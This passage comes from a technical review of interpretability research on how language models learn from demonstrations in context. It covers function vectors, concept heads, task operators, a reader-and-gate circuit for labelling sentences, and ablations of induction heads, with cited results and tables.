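They treated the prompt as a network of positions and cut links between them. To cut the link from position A to position B, they replaced the keys and values that B attends to at A with ones from a prompt of random words in the same layout. All other positions still received A's original keys and values. They cut every link except those in the simple account, which run from each input to its own answer, and from each answer and the query to the final separator. If this parallel circuit were the whole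 mechanism, cutting the other links would barely change accuracy.

| Task, with ten demonstrations | Parallel circuit | With links between demonstrations | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 41% | 80% | 88% |
| Capitalize a word | 55% | 97% | 99% |
| Present to past tense | 93% | 94% | 99% |
| Person to sport | 80% | 87% | 91% |

For the two tasks in the top rows, the parallel circuit loses about half the accuracy, and adding links between demonstrations restores most of it. Bakalova and colleagues therefore describe two stages. In roughly the lower half of the layers, later demonstrations pick up information from earlier ones (contextualization). In the middle and upper layers, the final position collects the results (aggregation). Most of the ten heads with the highest FV scores for each task were part of the circuit, and they worked mainly in the second stage.

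The need for contextualization on the country-to-capital task may be partly a weakness of the small model. The parallel circuit reached 78% in the 9-billion-parameter model and 80% in the 27-billion-parameter model, compared with 90% and 89% for the full models. On capitalization, however, the parallel circuit did even worse in the larger models than in the small one, reaching only 16% and 34%, although both full models scored 100%.

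Bakalova and colleagues next tested what each link carries by feeding it activations from a different prompt. Performance did not drop when the final position read other correct pairs in place of the original demonstrations, so these links carry the task and not particular words. Mismatched pairs of the right kind, such as France with London, destroyed performance on four of the five tasks. The fifth, naming an athlete's sport, kept over 90% of its accuracy. For that task, the demonstrations only need to show that the inputs are people and the outputs are sports. This is a problem for the FV score, because shuffling the prompt removes little information about such a task and leaves the heads little to restore.

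The links between demonstrations carried less specific information. In the country-to-capital task, breaking them seriously hurt performance only when the substitutes were no longer countries or capitals. An earlier demonstration therefore seems to help the model interpret a later one by indicating what kind of thing to expect, even if it doesn't convey the rule.

The experiment also bears on whether aggregation is a form of induction, in which case FV heads might favour demonstrations whose input resembles the new one. Bakalova and colleagues replaced either the keys or the queries in the aggregating links with ones from other prompts for the same task. Accuracy on country-to-capital was 81% in both cases, compared with 80% before, and accuracy on the other tasks changed just as little. The choice of demonstrations therefore doesn't depend on similarity to the query in these tasks, although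 heads in sentence-labelling tasks may well match on the query's class. The researchers note that the heads could still find the answers by literal induction, because every answer follows the same separator. Induction would then explain how the heads locate the answers, but not the information they collect there.

### Adding up separate signals

Knowing that the heads collect something from each demonstration leaves open how the pieces combine. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, propose that they simply add. The original function vector is an average over many prompts, so they first defined one for a single prompt, as the sum of the FV heads' outputs at its last token. They then masked attention so that the last token could read only demonstration $i$ and the query, which gave a smaller vector $v_i$ for that demonstration alone. Finally, they looked for weights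 $w_i$ that rebuild the full vector:

$$v_{\text{full}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, v_i$$

A head's output is always a weighted sum of values, but the attention weights depend on the whole prompt and could change when demonstrations are removed, so a fit of this kind is not guaranteed. Wang and colleagues made the test harder by requiring the same weights for every prompt in a batch, so that $w_2$, for instance, is the weight of the second demonstration in all of them.

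In Gemma-2 2B, the rebuilt vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.925 to the real ones (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular) and explained at least 87.5% of the real vectors' variation. Adding a rebuilt vector to a prompt without demonstrations recovered most of the accuracy that the real one gave.

Those figures are less impressive when compared with a control that took the small vectors from *other* prompts for the same task, where the cosine similarity was still often 0.80 to 0.85. Most of the fit comes from a direction that all prompts for a task share. The remaining gap shows that the contents of the individual prompt matter too, though some of that gap may come from the query, which can affect every $v_i$ in a prompt.

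The weights are informative when some demonstrations are ambiguous. The past tense of "put" is also "put", so the demonstration "put, put" fits both forming the past tense and copying. Bakalova and colleagues found that Gemma-2 2B was still right 95% of the time when seven of ten demonstrations were ambiguous in this way. The parallel circuit was right only 56% of the time, mostly because it copied.

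Wang and colleagues found that the model handles this by giving clear demonstrations more weight. In prompts with five demonstrations, the two clear ones had 46% of the total weight when the demonstrations couldn't attend to each other, and 77% when they could. In prompts with ten demonstrations, the three clear ones' share of the FV heads' attention to demonstrations also rose, from 32% (about an equal share) to 61%.

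Contextualization could improve the vector by redirecting the heads' attention or by changing the values they read. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues took the queries and keys from a run with or without contextualization and the values from either run, testing all four combinations. They did this in 180 settings, which covered six models, five ambiguous tasks, and different prompt lengths and arrangements. Redirected attention made the vector noticeably better in 146 settings. Changed values did so in 56, almost always together with redirected attention. Neither made much difference in 48 of the 90 settings with unambiguous tasks.

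This fits an odd result from the earlier study. Bakalova and colleagues replaced the activations that the final position reads at the clear demonstrations with activations from a prompt in which *every* demonstration was clear, and accuracy fell from 90% to 46%. The same replacement at the ambiguous demonstrations did not reduce accuracy. Apparently, a clear demonstration's representation has to reflect the ambiguity of the others before that demonstration can outweigh them, and a change in its key would make this possible.

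The final token's query also depends on the demonstrations. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with a query from a prompt with unrelated demonstrations, attention shifted back towards the ambiguous demonstrations in most of the ambiguous tasks. Replacing only the new input mainly reduced the total attention to demonstrations. So these heads match queries with keys, as an induction head does, but they seem to match on how much a demonstration reveals about the task. Capitalization was again an exception, because the new input had more influence on which demonstrations the heads attended to most.

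### Does the vector represent the task abstractly?

If a function vector represented "antonym" in general, it should be much the same whether the model writes the antonym or chooses it from a list. Todd and colleagues changed the wording and punctuation of their prompts in 20 ways, and the vectors still worked, with an average accuracy of 40.0% without demonstrations. But all of those prompts asked the model to write the answer, in the same language as before.

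*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested bigger changes in prompt format. It presented seven relations, including antonyms, categories and cause and effect, as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. In Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular between open and multiple-choice questions. In Llama-3.1-70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. The format therefore affected the vector far more than the relation did.

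The researchers then looked for heads that do represent the relation itself. For each head, they computed the cosine similarity $S_{ab}$ between its outputs on every pair of prompts $a$ and $b$. They set $M_{ab}$ to 1 if the two prompts involve the same relation, whatever the format, and to 0 otherwise. The head's score is the rank correlation between the two:

$$\text{score}_j = \rho(S^{(j)}, M)$$

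Summing the outputs of the highest-scoring heads gives a concept vector. The "concept" here is a relation between words, and these concept heads are different from the concept induction heads that copy whole words. Concept heads and FV heads occur at similar depths but are mostly different heads. The top 20 concept heads and the top 20 FV heads had 1, 0, 4 and 1 heads in common in the four models.

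To compare their effects, Opiełka and colleagues used prompts that show three antonym pairs, then two translations into French, and then a new word. For "salty", Llama-3.1-70B favours the French translation, and "sweet" has a probability of only 2%. Adding an antonym vector should make it favour "sweet". The table gives the tokens that gained most, in percentage points:

| Format that supplied the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
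|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open questions, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The French fragments are presumably the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, both opposites of "salty" or "bitter". So the function vector from French prompts encoded both the relation and the language, while the one from multiple-choice prompts mostly encoded the punctuation. The language signal isn't very specific, because vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the larger models towards French almost as strongly.

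Concept vectors do little when the prompt has no demonstrations, which is evidence against treating them as the real task representation. They can strengthen a relation that the prompt already contains but can't introduce one. Opiełka and colleagues also repeated the search for causal heads with patches from one format to another. This should have favoured heads that ignore format, but they again found the FV heads and not the concept heads. They suggest that concept heads may detect a relation that FV heads then act on, or may be a redundant backup, but their experiments don't distinguish these possibilities.

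The function vector's role partly explains this result. The vector forms at the last token, where the model has to produce the next one. In a multiple-choice prompt, the next token is a letter, and choosing the letter next to an antonym is a different function from writing the antonym. The finding is therefore evidence against the claim that the vector represents an abstract relation, but not against the claim that it represents the input-output mapping the prompt demonstrates. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends the extraction procedure to other kinds of prompt, such as written instructions. According to Opiełka and colleagues, it also finds that different ways of prompting produce different causal representations.

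### Tasks that one vector cannot carry

Most of these tasks map one word to another. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, give a theoretical reason why a single vector might fail on some others. They conjecture that an inserted task vector acts like one demonstration, a blend of all those in the original prompt. In a simplified transformer without the softmax, the model's prediction for a new input $x$ after $n$ demonstrations $(x_i, y_i)$ is proportional to

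$$\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i^\top\Big)\,x$$

With just one blended demonstration $(\tilde x, \tilde y)$, this becomes $\tilde y\,(\tilde x^\top x)$. This map has rank one, so its output is a multiple of $\tilde y$ for every input $x$.

The problem arises in tasks that combine a mapping with its inverse. If the map must send $x$ to $y$ and also $y$ to $x$, both must be multiples of $\tilde y$, which is possible only if $y = x$ or $y = -x$. Dong and colleagues tested such tasks, which they call bijections, in real language models and report that task vectors fail on them as predicted. But the limit isn't absolute in a real model, whose later layers are nonlinear. The function vector still got almost half of the antonyms right, even though antonyms also run in both directions.

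Reasoning tasks raise a different difficulty, because the model has to write many tokens and each depends on the details of the question. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, report that fixed vectors fail on such tasks, and they derive what a fixed vector leaves out. Let $u$ be a head's output on a prompt with demonstrations, and $u'$ its output if it couldn't attend to them. Splitting the attention sum into two parts gives, exactly,

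$$u = w\,u' + b$$

where $w$ is the share of attention that goes to everything except the demonstrations, and $b$ is what the head reads from the demonstrations. A head that gives them 70% of its attention has $w = 0.3$, so it also reads 70% less from the query. Adding a vector can imitate $b$, but it can't turn down $u'$, which differs for every input.

Their method, the task operator, averages $w$ and $b$ over a set of prompts and applies both when the model runs without demonstrations. On eight tasks, including school mathematics and graduate-level science questions, it did better overall than function vectors and three other methods that store a task in fixed form. The scaling may not be the main reason, because the operator also intervenes in every layer and at every position, including generated tokens, whereas a function vector is added at one layer. A fairer test of the scaling would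 add only the averaged $b$ at the same layers and positions, with $w$ left at 1.

### Longer prompts

Nearly all of this evidence comes from prompts with ten demonstrations or fewer. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) extracted function vectors from Llama-2-7B with 4 to 10 demonstrations and found that each additional demonstration changed the vector's direction less than the one before.

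The additive account suggests why. Since attention weights sum to one, the FV heads compute something close to a weighted average of the demonstrations' signals, and an average doesn't grow with the number of demonstrations. If each signal were the true task direction plus independent noise, the noise in the average of $n$ demonstrations would shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Going from 10 demonstrations to 1,000 would then reduce the noise by a factor of ten, which helps little if the direction is already good enough at 10.

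Only a few checks go beyond that range. Wang and colleagues repeated their reconstruction with 20 demonstrations on two tasks. For country-to-capital in Gemma-2 2B, the cosine similarity between the rebuilt and real vectors was 0.918, and the rebuilt vector kept 94% of the real one's effect. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the similarity was lower, at 0.846, but the rebuilt vector worked slightly better than the real one. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024), which studies prompts that mix several tasks, extracted task vectors in the style of Hendel and colleagues from prompts with 60 demonstrations.

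To handle many demonstrations, Xiong and colleagues split them into separate batches, extract an operator from each and average the results, so no single prompt has to hold them all. They report that this method uses many demonstrations effectively. Because demonstrations in different batches cannot attend to one another, the method may lose some of the benefit of contextualization when many demonstrations are ambiguous.

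## A circuit for labelling sentences from demonstrations

A function vector triggers a task the model already knows, such as naming capitals, and the heads that build it collect much the same information for any new input. That can't be enough when a prompt labels some sentences "quil" and others "zorp". The weights don't link these invented labels to any kind of sentence, so the model must get the pairing from the prompt and choose which label to copy based on the new sentence.

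Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters label sentences from demonstrations. Their main tests use two classes, short sentences and at most twelve demonstrations, and they ran most of the detailed tests on Qwen3-4B. In one prompt, each "sentence" is three made-up words. The first two lines are "kludom trolom blidom -> quil" and "tratak grodak gridak -> zorp". Six lines have words ending in "-om" and the label "quil", and six have words ending in "-ak" and the label "zorp". The prompt ends with "grinom blorom skedom ->", so the right answer is "quil".

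On their account, Qwen3-4B finds it like this:

1. In the middle layers, writer heads store the class of each sentence at the label token that follows it. The first "quil" then carries both its own identity and a mark for the "-om" class.
2. At the final arrow, two heads in layers 22 and 23 write a code for the class of the new sentence.
3. About ninety reader heads in the upper layers match this code against the marks. They attend to the labels of the matching class, which are the six "quil"s, and copy them to the arrow.
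4. The last layers turn what the readers collected into logits. Meanwhile, brake heads write against whichever label came last. In this prompt that is also "quil", so the brakes oppose the right answer.

A gate controls the third step. If no label in the prompt occurs twice, most of the readers' attention stays on the attention sink and they copy little.

The first three steps follow the same plan as the two-layer induction circuit, except that each label stores a class instead of a token. The same heads also label sentences by topic, language, implied sentiment, and whether they are questions. Matching repeated tokens would not be enough for most of these tasks, though matching a shared token for "-om" might partly explain the made-up example.

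### Labels travel through values, classes through keys

In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) had already suggested this division of labour. They gave Llama-7B and GPT-J four sentences labelled "foo" or "bar", followed by a fifth to label. In each model they found six heads that promoted "foo" and six that promoted "bar". The values at the label tokens carried the label, and when they swapped the labels, the heads' attention changed more consistently than the values did. They proposed that queries and keys measure how similar the new sentence is to each demonstration, while values supply the label.

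Removing the six heads that favoured the right label lowered average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%, far below chance. Removing the other six usually raised accuracy to nearly 100%. The ablation is therefore mainly evidence that each group pushes the model towards one label, and weaker evidence about how the heads compare sentences.

Gao and Gao tested the division more directly with two kinds of prompt pair, one in which they exchanged only the labels and one in which they exchanged only the sentences. They then transplanted only the values, or only the keys, that eight of the readers use. The table gives the change in the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats.

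| What differs between the prompts | Whole effect | Eight readers' values | Eight readers' keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | −7.18 | −2.16 | +0.56 |
| Sentences | −2.87 | +0.10 | −0.55 |

Changing the labels affects the margin through the values, while changing the sentences affects it through the keys. Transplanting the keys for a label change, or the values for a sentence change, moved the margin slightly in the wrong direction. Eight heads account for only 30% of the label effect and 19% of the sentence effect, but transplanting both keys and values at the label tokens throughout layers 21 to 29 accounted for 2.35 of the 2.87 nats when sentences were exchanged. The label tokens were identical in the two prompts, so this difference must come from information that earlier heads had stored at those tokens.

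For exchanged labels, transplanting the keys and values at the label tokens in *every* layer reproduces the effect exactly. Gao and Gao prove that this would happen even in an untrained network, because the label tokens are the only positions where the two prompts differ. The exact match is therefore not stronger evidence. Gao and Gao credit a reviewer with this point.

The storing seems to take several layers. In SmolLM3-3B, Gao and Gao manually added the class mark to the label tokens for classes that the model doesn't learn from demonstrations alone. Adding a fixed amount in one layer raised the margin by 0.37 nats, and dividing the same amount among four layers raised it by 0.56. Doubling the amount reduced the one-layer gain to 0.20 and increased the four-layer gain to 0.69. Each layer may therefore rework what the previous one wrote, much like the contextualization stage that precedes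 function vectors.

The writers can't store a class that the model doesn't represent. These models never learned from demonstrations to label words by their third letter or by whether they had an even number of letters, and no linear classifier could read those properties from the stream at the arrow. On such prompts, writing a usable class mark into the label tokens and the query by hand raised accuracy from 50% to 71%.

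### The code for the new sentence

To find which components carry the class of the new sentence, Gao and Gao replaced that sentence with one from the other class and transplanted activations at the final arrow. The replacement changed the margin by 1.33 nats. Two heads, one in layer 22 and one in layer 23, carried 0.53 of that change, while random pairs of heads from the same layers carried less than 0.05.

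The class direction that these heads write is almost perpendicular to the one in the label tokens, with a cosine similarity of 0.07. It is fitted instead to the readers' query matrices. About 64% of it lies in the directions those matrices respond to when they match a class, compared with 4% for random directions. When Gao and Gao held the attention queries of layers 24 to 35 at their original values, 93% of the two heads' effect disappeared.

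*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) found a similar split using another method. On a sentiment task, the top head for recognizing the set of possible labels attended to the labels in the demonstrations, while the top head for choosing between them attended to the new sentence. The heads that recognized the label set were largely the same across datasets, while those that chose between labels varied more.

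### The gate

Copying a label helps only when the prompt contains demonstrations, which ordinary text rarely contains, so Gao and Gao looked for something that switches the readers on. Qwen3-4B gives the right label about 20% of the time after one demonstration per class, 60% to 80% after two, and 96% after six. The model can retrieve a label that appears only once as long as other labels in the prompt repeat, so the number of examples of the right class isn't what matters most.

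Gao and Gao isolated the signal with pairs of four-demonstration prompts. In each pair, one prompt uses "foo" and "bar" twice each. The other is identical except that "vex" and "baz" replace the two later labels, so no label repeats. At the final arrow in layer 23, a single direction separates the two kinds of prompt perfectly, including pairs they hadn't used to find it. The stream's projection onto this direction is about +18 when labels repeat and −21 when they don't.

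The signal begins with 16 heads in layers 1 to 9 that attend from a label to earlier copies of the same token. Heads in layers 20 to 23 then pool the result over all the labels and carry it to the arrow. Ablating 16 random heads changed the projection on repeating prompts by at most 0.7, while ablating the 16 early heads lowered it from +18.3 to −0.3, about halfway to the value for prompts without repeats. Gao and Gao don't know what accounts for the other half of the difference. Finding earlier copies of the current token is also the first step in the position-shifting variant of the induction circuit, so the gate may reuse a component that is also used for literal copying.

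When Gao and Gao added the gate direction to a prompt without repeats, the sink's attention score fell relative to those of the matching labels by 1.75, 3.25 and 3.65 points in three strong readers. In a softmax, that multiplies the weight of the matching labels relative to the sink by about 6 to 38. The matching labels' scores rose relative to those of non-matching labels by less than half a point. The gate therefore mainly affects whether the readers read, and has much less effect on which labels they read. Removing the gate direction from the queries of twenty readers removed only a quarter to a third of what it had added to the margin, so the gate doesn't work only through the readers they tested.

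A theoretical result suggests that heads like these need a sink. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, considers a task in which a model must output the average of the preceding tokens when it meets a trigger, and zero everywhere else. A one-layer softmax model can solve this almost perfectly only if it puts nearly all its attention on the first token at every position without a trigger. The model doesn't need a sink if its attention weights don't have to sum to one. For deeper softmax models, the theorem guarantees only that a sink appears in some layer at some position.

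A reader resembles this model, with a repeated label as the trigger, but attending to the sink doesn't turn it off completely. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) points out that a head with all its attention on a sink outputs zero only if the sink's value vector is zero, and finds that trained heads learn values close to zero. In Qwen3-4B, zeroing the sink's value in the reader layers lowered the margin by 0.33 nats on prompts without repeats and had no measurable effect on prompts with them. Replacing it with the sink's value from another prompt lowered the margin by 1.50 nats. What readers add to the residual stream while attending to the sink therefore affects the answer.

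### Readers and brakes

Gao and Gao ranked the readers on one set of prompts, then removed the top twenty on a new set. This lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. The average margin with twelve demonstrations is only about 0.7 nats (the right label is twice as probable as the wrong one), so removing the top twenty readers eliminates it. Removing the most important reader alone lowers the margin by only 0.09 nats.

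Removing 24 brake heads, in contrast, raised the margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for 24 random heads. The brakes reduce the model's confidence in the right answer, but according to Gao and Gao, the model keeps them because the readers give more weight to recent labels. The readers' attention scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 points from the first label to the last, so all else equal, the last label gets between 1.6 and 2.3 times the weight of the first. Without the brakes, the model is biased towards whichever label came last. When they are present, shuffling the demonstrations leaves the average margin unchanged, although it still moves the margin by more than one nat on half of the prompts.

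Others have traced this recency bias to the matching itself. When Yu and Ananiadou removed the effect of position from attention in the heads they studied, the bias fell by 17%. Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* that a model encodes two sentences more similarly when they are close together in the prompt, which would make recent demonstrations look like better matches. FV heads have the same bias, but part of the correction happens in their attention. Wang and colleagues report that when ten demonstrations can attend to one another, the centre of these heads' attention moves about half a demonstration earlier in the prompt.

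*Copy Suppression* (2023) had already described heads in GPT-2 Small that suppress copying, and suggested that they may form during training to restrain other heads that copy too readily. Gao and Gao tested a related idea by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on many-shot prompts, where following the latest label lowers accuracy. They expected the brakes to get stronger, but after 400 training steps, removing the brakes raised the margin by 1.32 nats, compared with 1.44 in a version trained on few-shot prompts. The readers had become about three times as important in both versions. It is still unknown what sets the strength of the brakes.

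The balance can also fail. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) corrupted a single demonstration in prompts where the model had to infer an arithmetic operation or the meanings of made-up words. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58, depending on where the corrupted demonstration appeared. On the arithmetic task, when the corruption turned Qwen3-4B's right answers into wrong ones, 81% of those wrong answers followed the corrupted rule, which had appeared only once. Jiao and colleagues trace the errors to some heads that favour particular positions and to later heads that lower support for the right answer. Gao and Gao think their brakes resolve such conflicts between recent labels, but they haven't tested them on these tasks.

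### A fixed budget of attention

How much attention does a reader give to the labels that match? Suppose the prompt has $N$ labels, of which $n$ match the new sentence. Let each matching label have an attention score $L$ points above each non-matching one, and let $R$ be the combined weight of the sink and all the remaining text, on a scale where one non-matching label weighs 1. The softmax then gives the matching labels a share of

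$$m = \frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L} + (N-n) + R}$$

For example, if $L = 2$ and $R = 20$, then with twelve demonstrations, six matching labels weigh $6 \times 7.4 \approx 44$, the other six labels weigh 6 in total, and everything else weighs 20. The matching labels' share is $44/70$, or 0.63. With eighteen demonstrations, nine of them matching, the share rises to 0.70.

This is trivial algebra, but whether one pair of constants describes a head on different prompts is an empirical question. Gao and Gao fitted the constants for each head on twelve-demonstration prompts with two to six classes. The formula matched the measured share to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B and 124 of 125 in Llama-3.2-3B. With the same constants, it also predicted attention fairly well on prompts with only one label per class, with median errors of 0.07 and 0.04, respectively.

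The formula failed on eighteen-demonstration prompts, with median errors of 0.15 and 0.13, above the limit of 0.07 that Gao and Gao had set for success. It predicted too much attention to the matching labels for more than 90% of heads. One strong reader's total attention to these labels was 0.18 when there were six and 0.19 when there were nine, so the average share per label fell from 3.0% to 2.1%. The sink's share also stayed nearly constant across the two prompt lengths, at about 0.35 in the sharpest Qwen readers. Each head thus behaves as if it divided a fixed amount of attention among the matching labels, however many there are.

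The softmax formula holds for any head whose scores meet its assumptions, so the scores must change as the prompt grows. A small change would be enough. In the illustration, lowering $L$ from 2 to 1.7 keeps the share at 0.63 with eighteen demonstrations. Gao and Gao can't say what causes the change, and they can't determine from the fit which score changed, because $R$ combines the sink with the other text.

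This problem differs from the dilution that affects retrieval heads, where one right position loses attention to a growing number of wrong ones. Here the number of right positions grows in proportion to the prompt's length, and the fixed-score formula predicts that readers should do slightly better.

### Why so many heads?

Since the final residual stream is a sum, the margin divides exactly into direct contributions from each head and MLP. Suppose head $i$ gives a share $m_i$ of its attention to labels whose values differ by $\Delta v$. Its direct contribution can't exceed

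$$\frac{m_i\,\lVert W_{OV}^{(i)} \Delta v\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}{\rho}$$

where $W_{OV}^{(i)}$ is the product of the head's value and output matrices, $w$ is the direction that raises the right label's logit over the wrong one's, and $\rho$ is the overall size of the final stream. If this limit is at most $\beta$ for every head, a margin $M$ that comes from heads' direct contributions needs at least $M/\beta$ of them.

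In Qwen3-4B, no head directly wrote more than 0.2 nats to the margin, so a margin of 0.68 needs at least four heads and one of 1.3 needs at least seven. The model uses many more. When Gao and Gao switched the class of the new sentence, 14 heads wrote half of the change and 46 wrote 80% of it. They argue that the model relies on many heads because of this limit on each head's output, called the gain bound, and not because single heads lack information. Their evidence is that one reader's attention already weakly distinguishes the two classes.

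The bound implies that searching this model for one head responsible for the answer is futile. It explains the ninety readers less convincingly, because they write little of the answer themselves. The main reader layers contributed 0.14 nats directly to the average margin, compared with 0.66 from attention in layers 30 to 35. The bound also takes the trained weights as given, so it can't explain why training didn't produce a few stronger heads.

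Gao and Gao's follow-up also suggests that output is not the only constraint. If it were, amplifying a few readers should make up for removing the rest. Doubling the output of three readers raised the margin by 0.40 nats on prompts with rare-word labels, so their output does limit the margin. But removing seventeen other readers lowered it by 0.89 nats, and even with the three at four times their normal output, the model remained 0.46 nats below its original margin. At eight times, it did worse, so the seventeen evidently carry information that the three lack.

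### Replication in SmolLM3 and Llama

Gao and Gao repeated most of these tests in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, selecting heads separately for each model. They counted a result as replicated if it had the same sign and was distinguishable from zero and from a matched control. Effect sizes did not have to match, and they differed by up to a factor of three.

One test transplants the outputs of twenty readers from a prompt with the classes exchanged, then holds the inputs of later components at their original values to see where the readers' output goes. These are the changes in margin with rare-word labels:

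| | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging the classes | −1.80 | −2.05 | −1.92 |
| Twenty readers' outputs alone | −1.08 | −2.16 | −0.86 |
| Same, with late attention held fixed | −0.81 | −1.38 | −1.02 |
| Same, with late attention and MLPs held fixed | −0.39 | −0.79 | −1.09 |

The readers account for much of the effect in every model. In Qwen and SmolLM3, later heads and MLPs pass on most of what the readers collect, while in Llama the readers affect the logits directly.

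Llama also has brakes, although no single head in its upper layers changes the margin by more than 0.12 nats. Removing its 24 strongest brakes together raised the margin by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for random heads. Removing its top 20 readers lowered the margin by 0.56 nats, but had no detectable effect with six demonstrations instead of twelve. The division between values and keys also held in both models, but they spread the job of Qwen's pair of query heads over many heads.

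The gate replicated only in part. Adding its direction opened the readers in all three models, and removing that direction from the readers' queries reversed some of the gain. But the gate is weak in Llama, which still gives a label on 67% of prompts without repeats, compared with 10% for Qwen. Removing the heads that detect repeated labels shifted the gate signal as expected in every model, but changed the answer as expected only in Qwen. In Llama, the 16 heads with the highest induction scores keep the middle-layer readers' attention on the sink, so ablating those heads raised the margin by about a nat.

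To test whether the named heads are enough, Gao and Gao kept only those heads at the final arrow and replaced every other head's output there with its output on another prompt with the same two labels. The model kept 50% to 60% of its margin with 79 of Qwen's 1,152 heads, and almost none with a random set of about the same size. A larger set of 189 heads did better than the full model, because the late heads it left out lower the margin on balance. The test covers only the reading stage, since every other position ran normally. The result also depends heavily on what replaces the other heads' outputs. When Gao and Gao used average outputs over ordinary text, the named heads did no better than random ones.

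### When the labels mean something

Most real prompts use labels like "positive" or "food", which the model can connect to a sentence without demonstrations. Gao and Gao gave Qwen3-4B the same sentences with natural labels, such as "animal" for sentences about animals, and with those labels swapped. The model favoured the label that the demonstrations call for by 5.40 nats with natural labels and by 0.35 nats with swapped labels. Half the sum of these margins, 2.87 nats, is the part that comes from the demonstrations, and half the difference, 2.52 nats, is the part that comes from the meaning of the labels. The two parts are also close to equal in the other models, so at this size the meaning of swapped labels nearly cancels the effect of the demonstrations, though the balance shifts in larger models.

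The part that follows meaning mostly bypasses the circuit, but the lookup also changes. Most of the heads that bring Qwen's set to 189 matter when the label is a real word but barely matter when it is an arbitrary token.

This may explain why an earlier test made the circuit look less important. Cho and colleagues had proposed a similar sequence, in which the model encodes each sentence, merges the result into the label token, and retrieves the labels whose sentences resemble the new one. They tested it on Llama 3 8B with four demonstrations and ordinary labels. Accuracy was 68.6% with the demonstrations and 50.7% without them. Cutting the links from the label tokens to the final position lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points, while cutting the links that merge each sentence into its label lowered it by only 3.4. The model could evidently get some of the same information by other routes.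 One is to read its own earlier predictions, which it forms just before each label in the demonstrations, but cutting that route alone lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points.

The behaviour of language models on ordinary classification tasks is consistent with a lookup. In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) trained standard classifiers on the same demonstrations they gave to three language models, across six datasets. When the demonstrations were relevant to the new text, the models behaved much like the classifiers. On average, they were closer to a classifier that copies the labels of the nearest examples than to logistic regression, which fits a boundary. When the demonstrations were less relevant, the models did better than both classifiers, presumably because they could use what they had already learned.

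That fallback can fail when the labels in the demonstrations are bad enough. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) tested six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters and found that accuracy fell to 12% or less when every demonstration had the same label. When the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words, the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words. A circuit that copies from label positions can supply only the labels at those positions, and in these prompts it seems to have outweighed the models' stored information about the right answer.

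## Whether in-context learning depends on induction heads

Olsson and colleagues' proposal that induction heads may account for most in-context learning can be read as two claims, either of which could be true without the other. One is that induction heads perform in-context learning in a trained model, so removing them would remove the ability. The other is that they must form first because other abilities develop from them, even if the finished model hardly uses them. As Barez and colleagues point out, ablating a head in a finished model can show that the model depends on it at that point in training, but not that the ability developed because the head formed.

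### Ablations that found induction heads essential

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) argued directly for the claim about trained models. They ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages. As a control, they did the same to random heads from the same layers.

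In one of their tasks, the model labels four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeat two letters, such as "X H X H", and "Bar" if they are random. In another, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy with ten demonstrations, where guessing would give about 50%.

| Task | Full model | Without top 1% of induction heads | Without 1% at random | Without top 3% of induction heads | Without 3% at random |
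|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |

One percent of this model's heads is only about ten, so the effect on the first task is very large. The pattern was similar on ordinary text. On a task of judging whether a sentence is subjective, removing the top 1% of heads eliminated 64% of the benefit of ten demonstrations over none, while removing random heads eliminated 12%.

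Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place and blocked only the attention that induction would produce, from each token to those that had followed similar tokens earlier. This reduced performance about as much as removing the heads did in Llama-3-8B, and more in InternLM2-20B. With 3% of heads affected, InternLM2-20B's accuracy on repeated letters fell from 88.1% to 72.5% when they removed the heads and to 61.2% when they blocked only this attention.

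This result doesn't establish that the heads matter because they perform induction, although it seems to. At the final colon, where the model must choose a label, the tokens that followed earlier colons are the demonstrations' labels. FV heads also attend mainly to the demonstrations' answers, so blocking attention to these tokens would disable any FV heads in the group too. The result therefore doesn't distinguish heads that copy "Foo" from heads that collect information about the task from the labels.

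An earlier paper, *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022), removed attention heads from OPT-66B, a model with 66 billion parameters, starting with the least important. Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the heads were gone. Few-shot performance evidently depends on a minority of heads, but researchers disagree about which ones.

### Separating induction heads from FV heads

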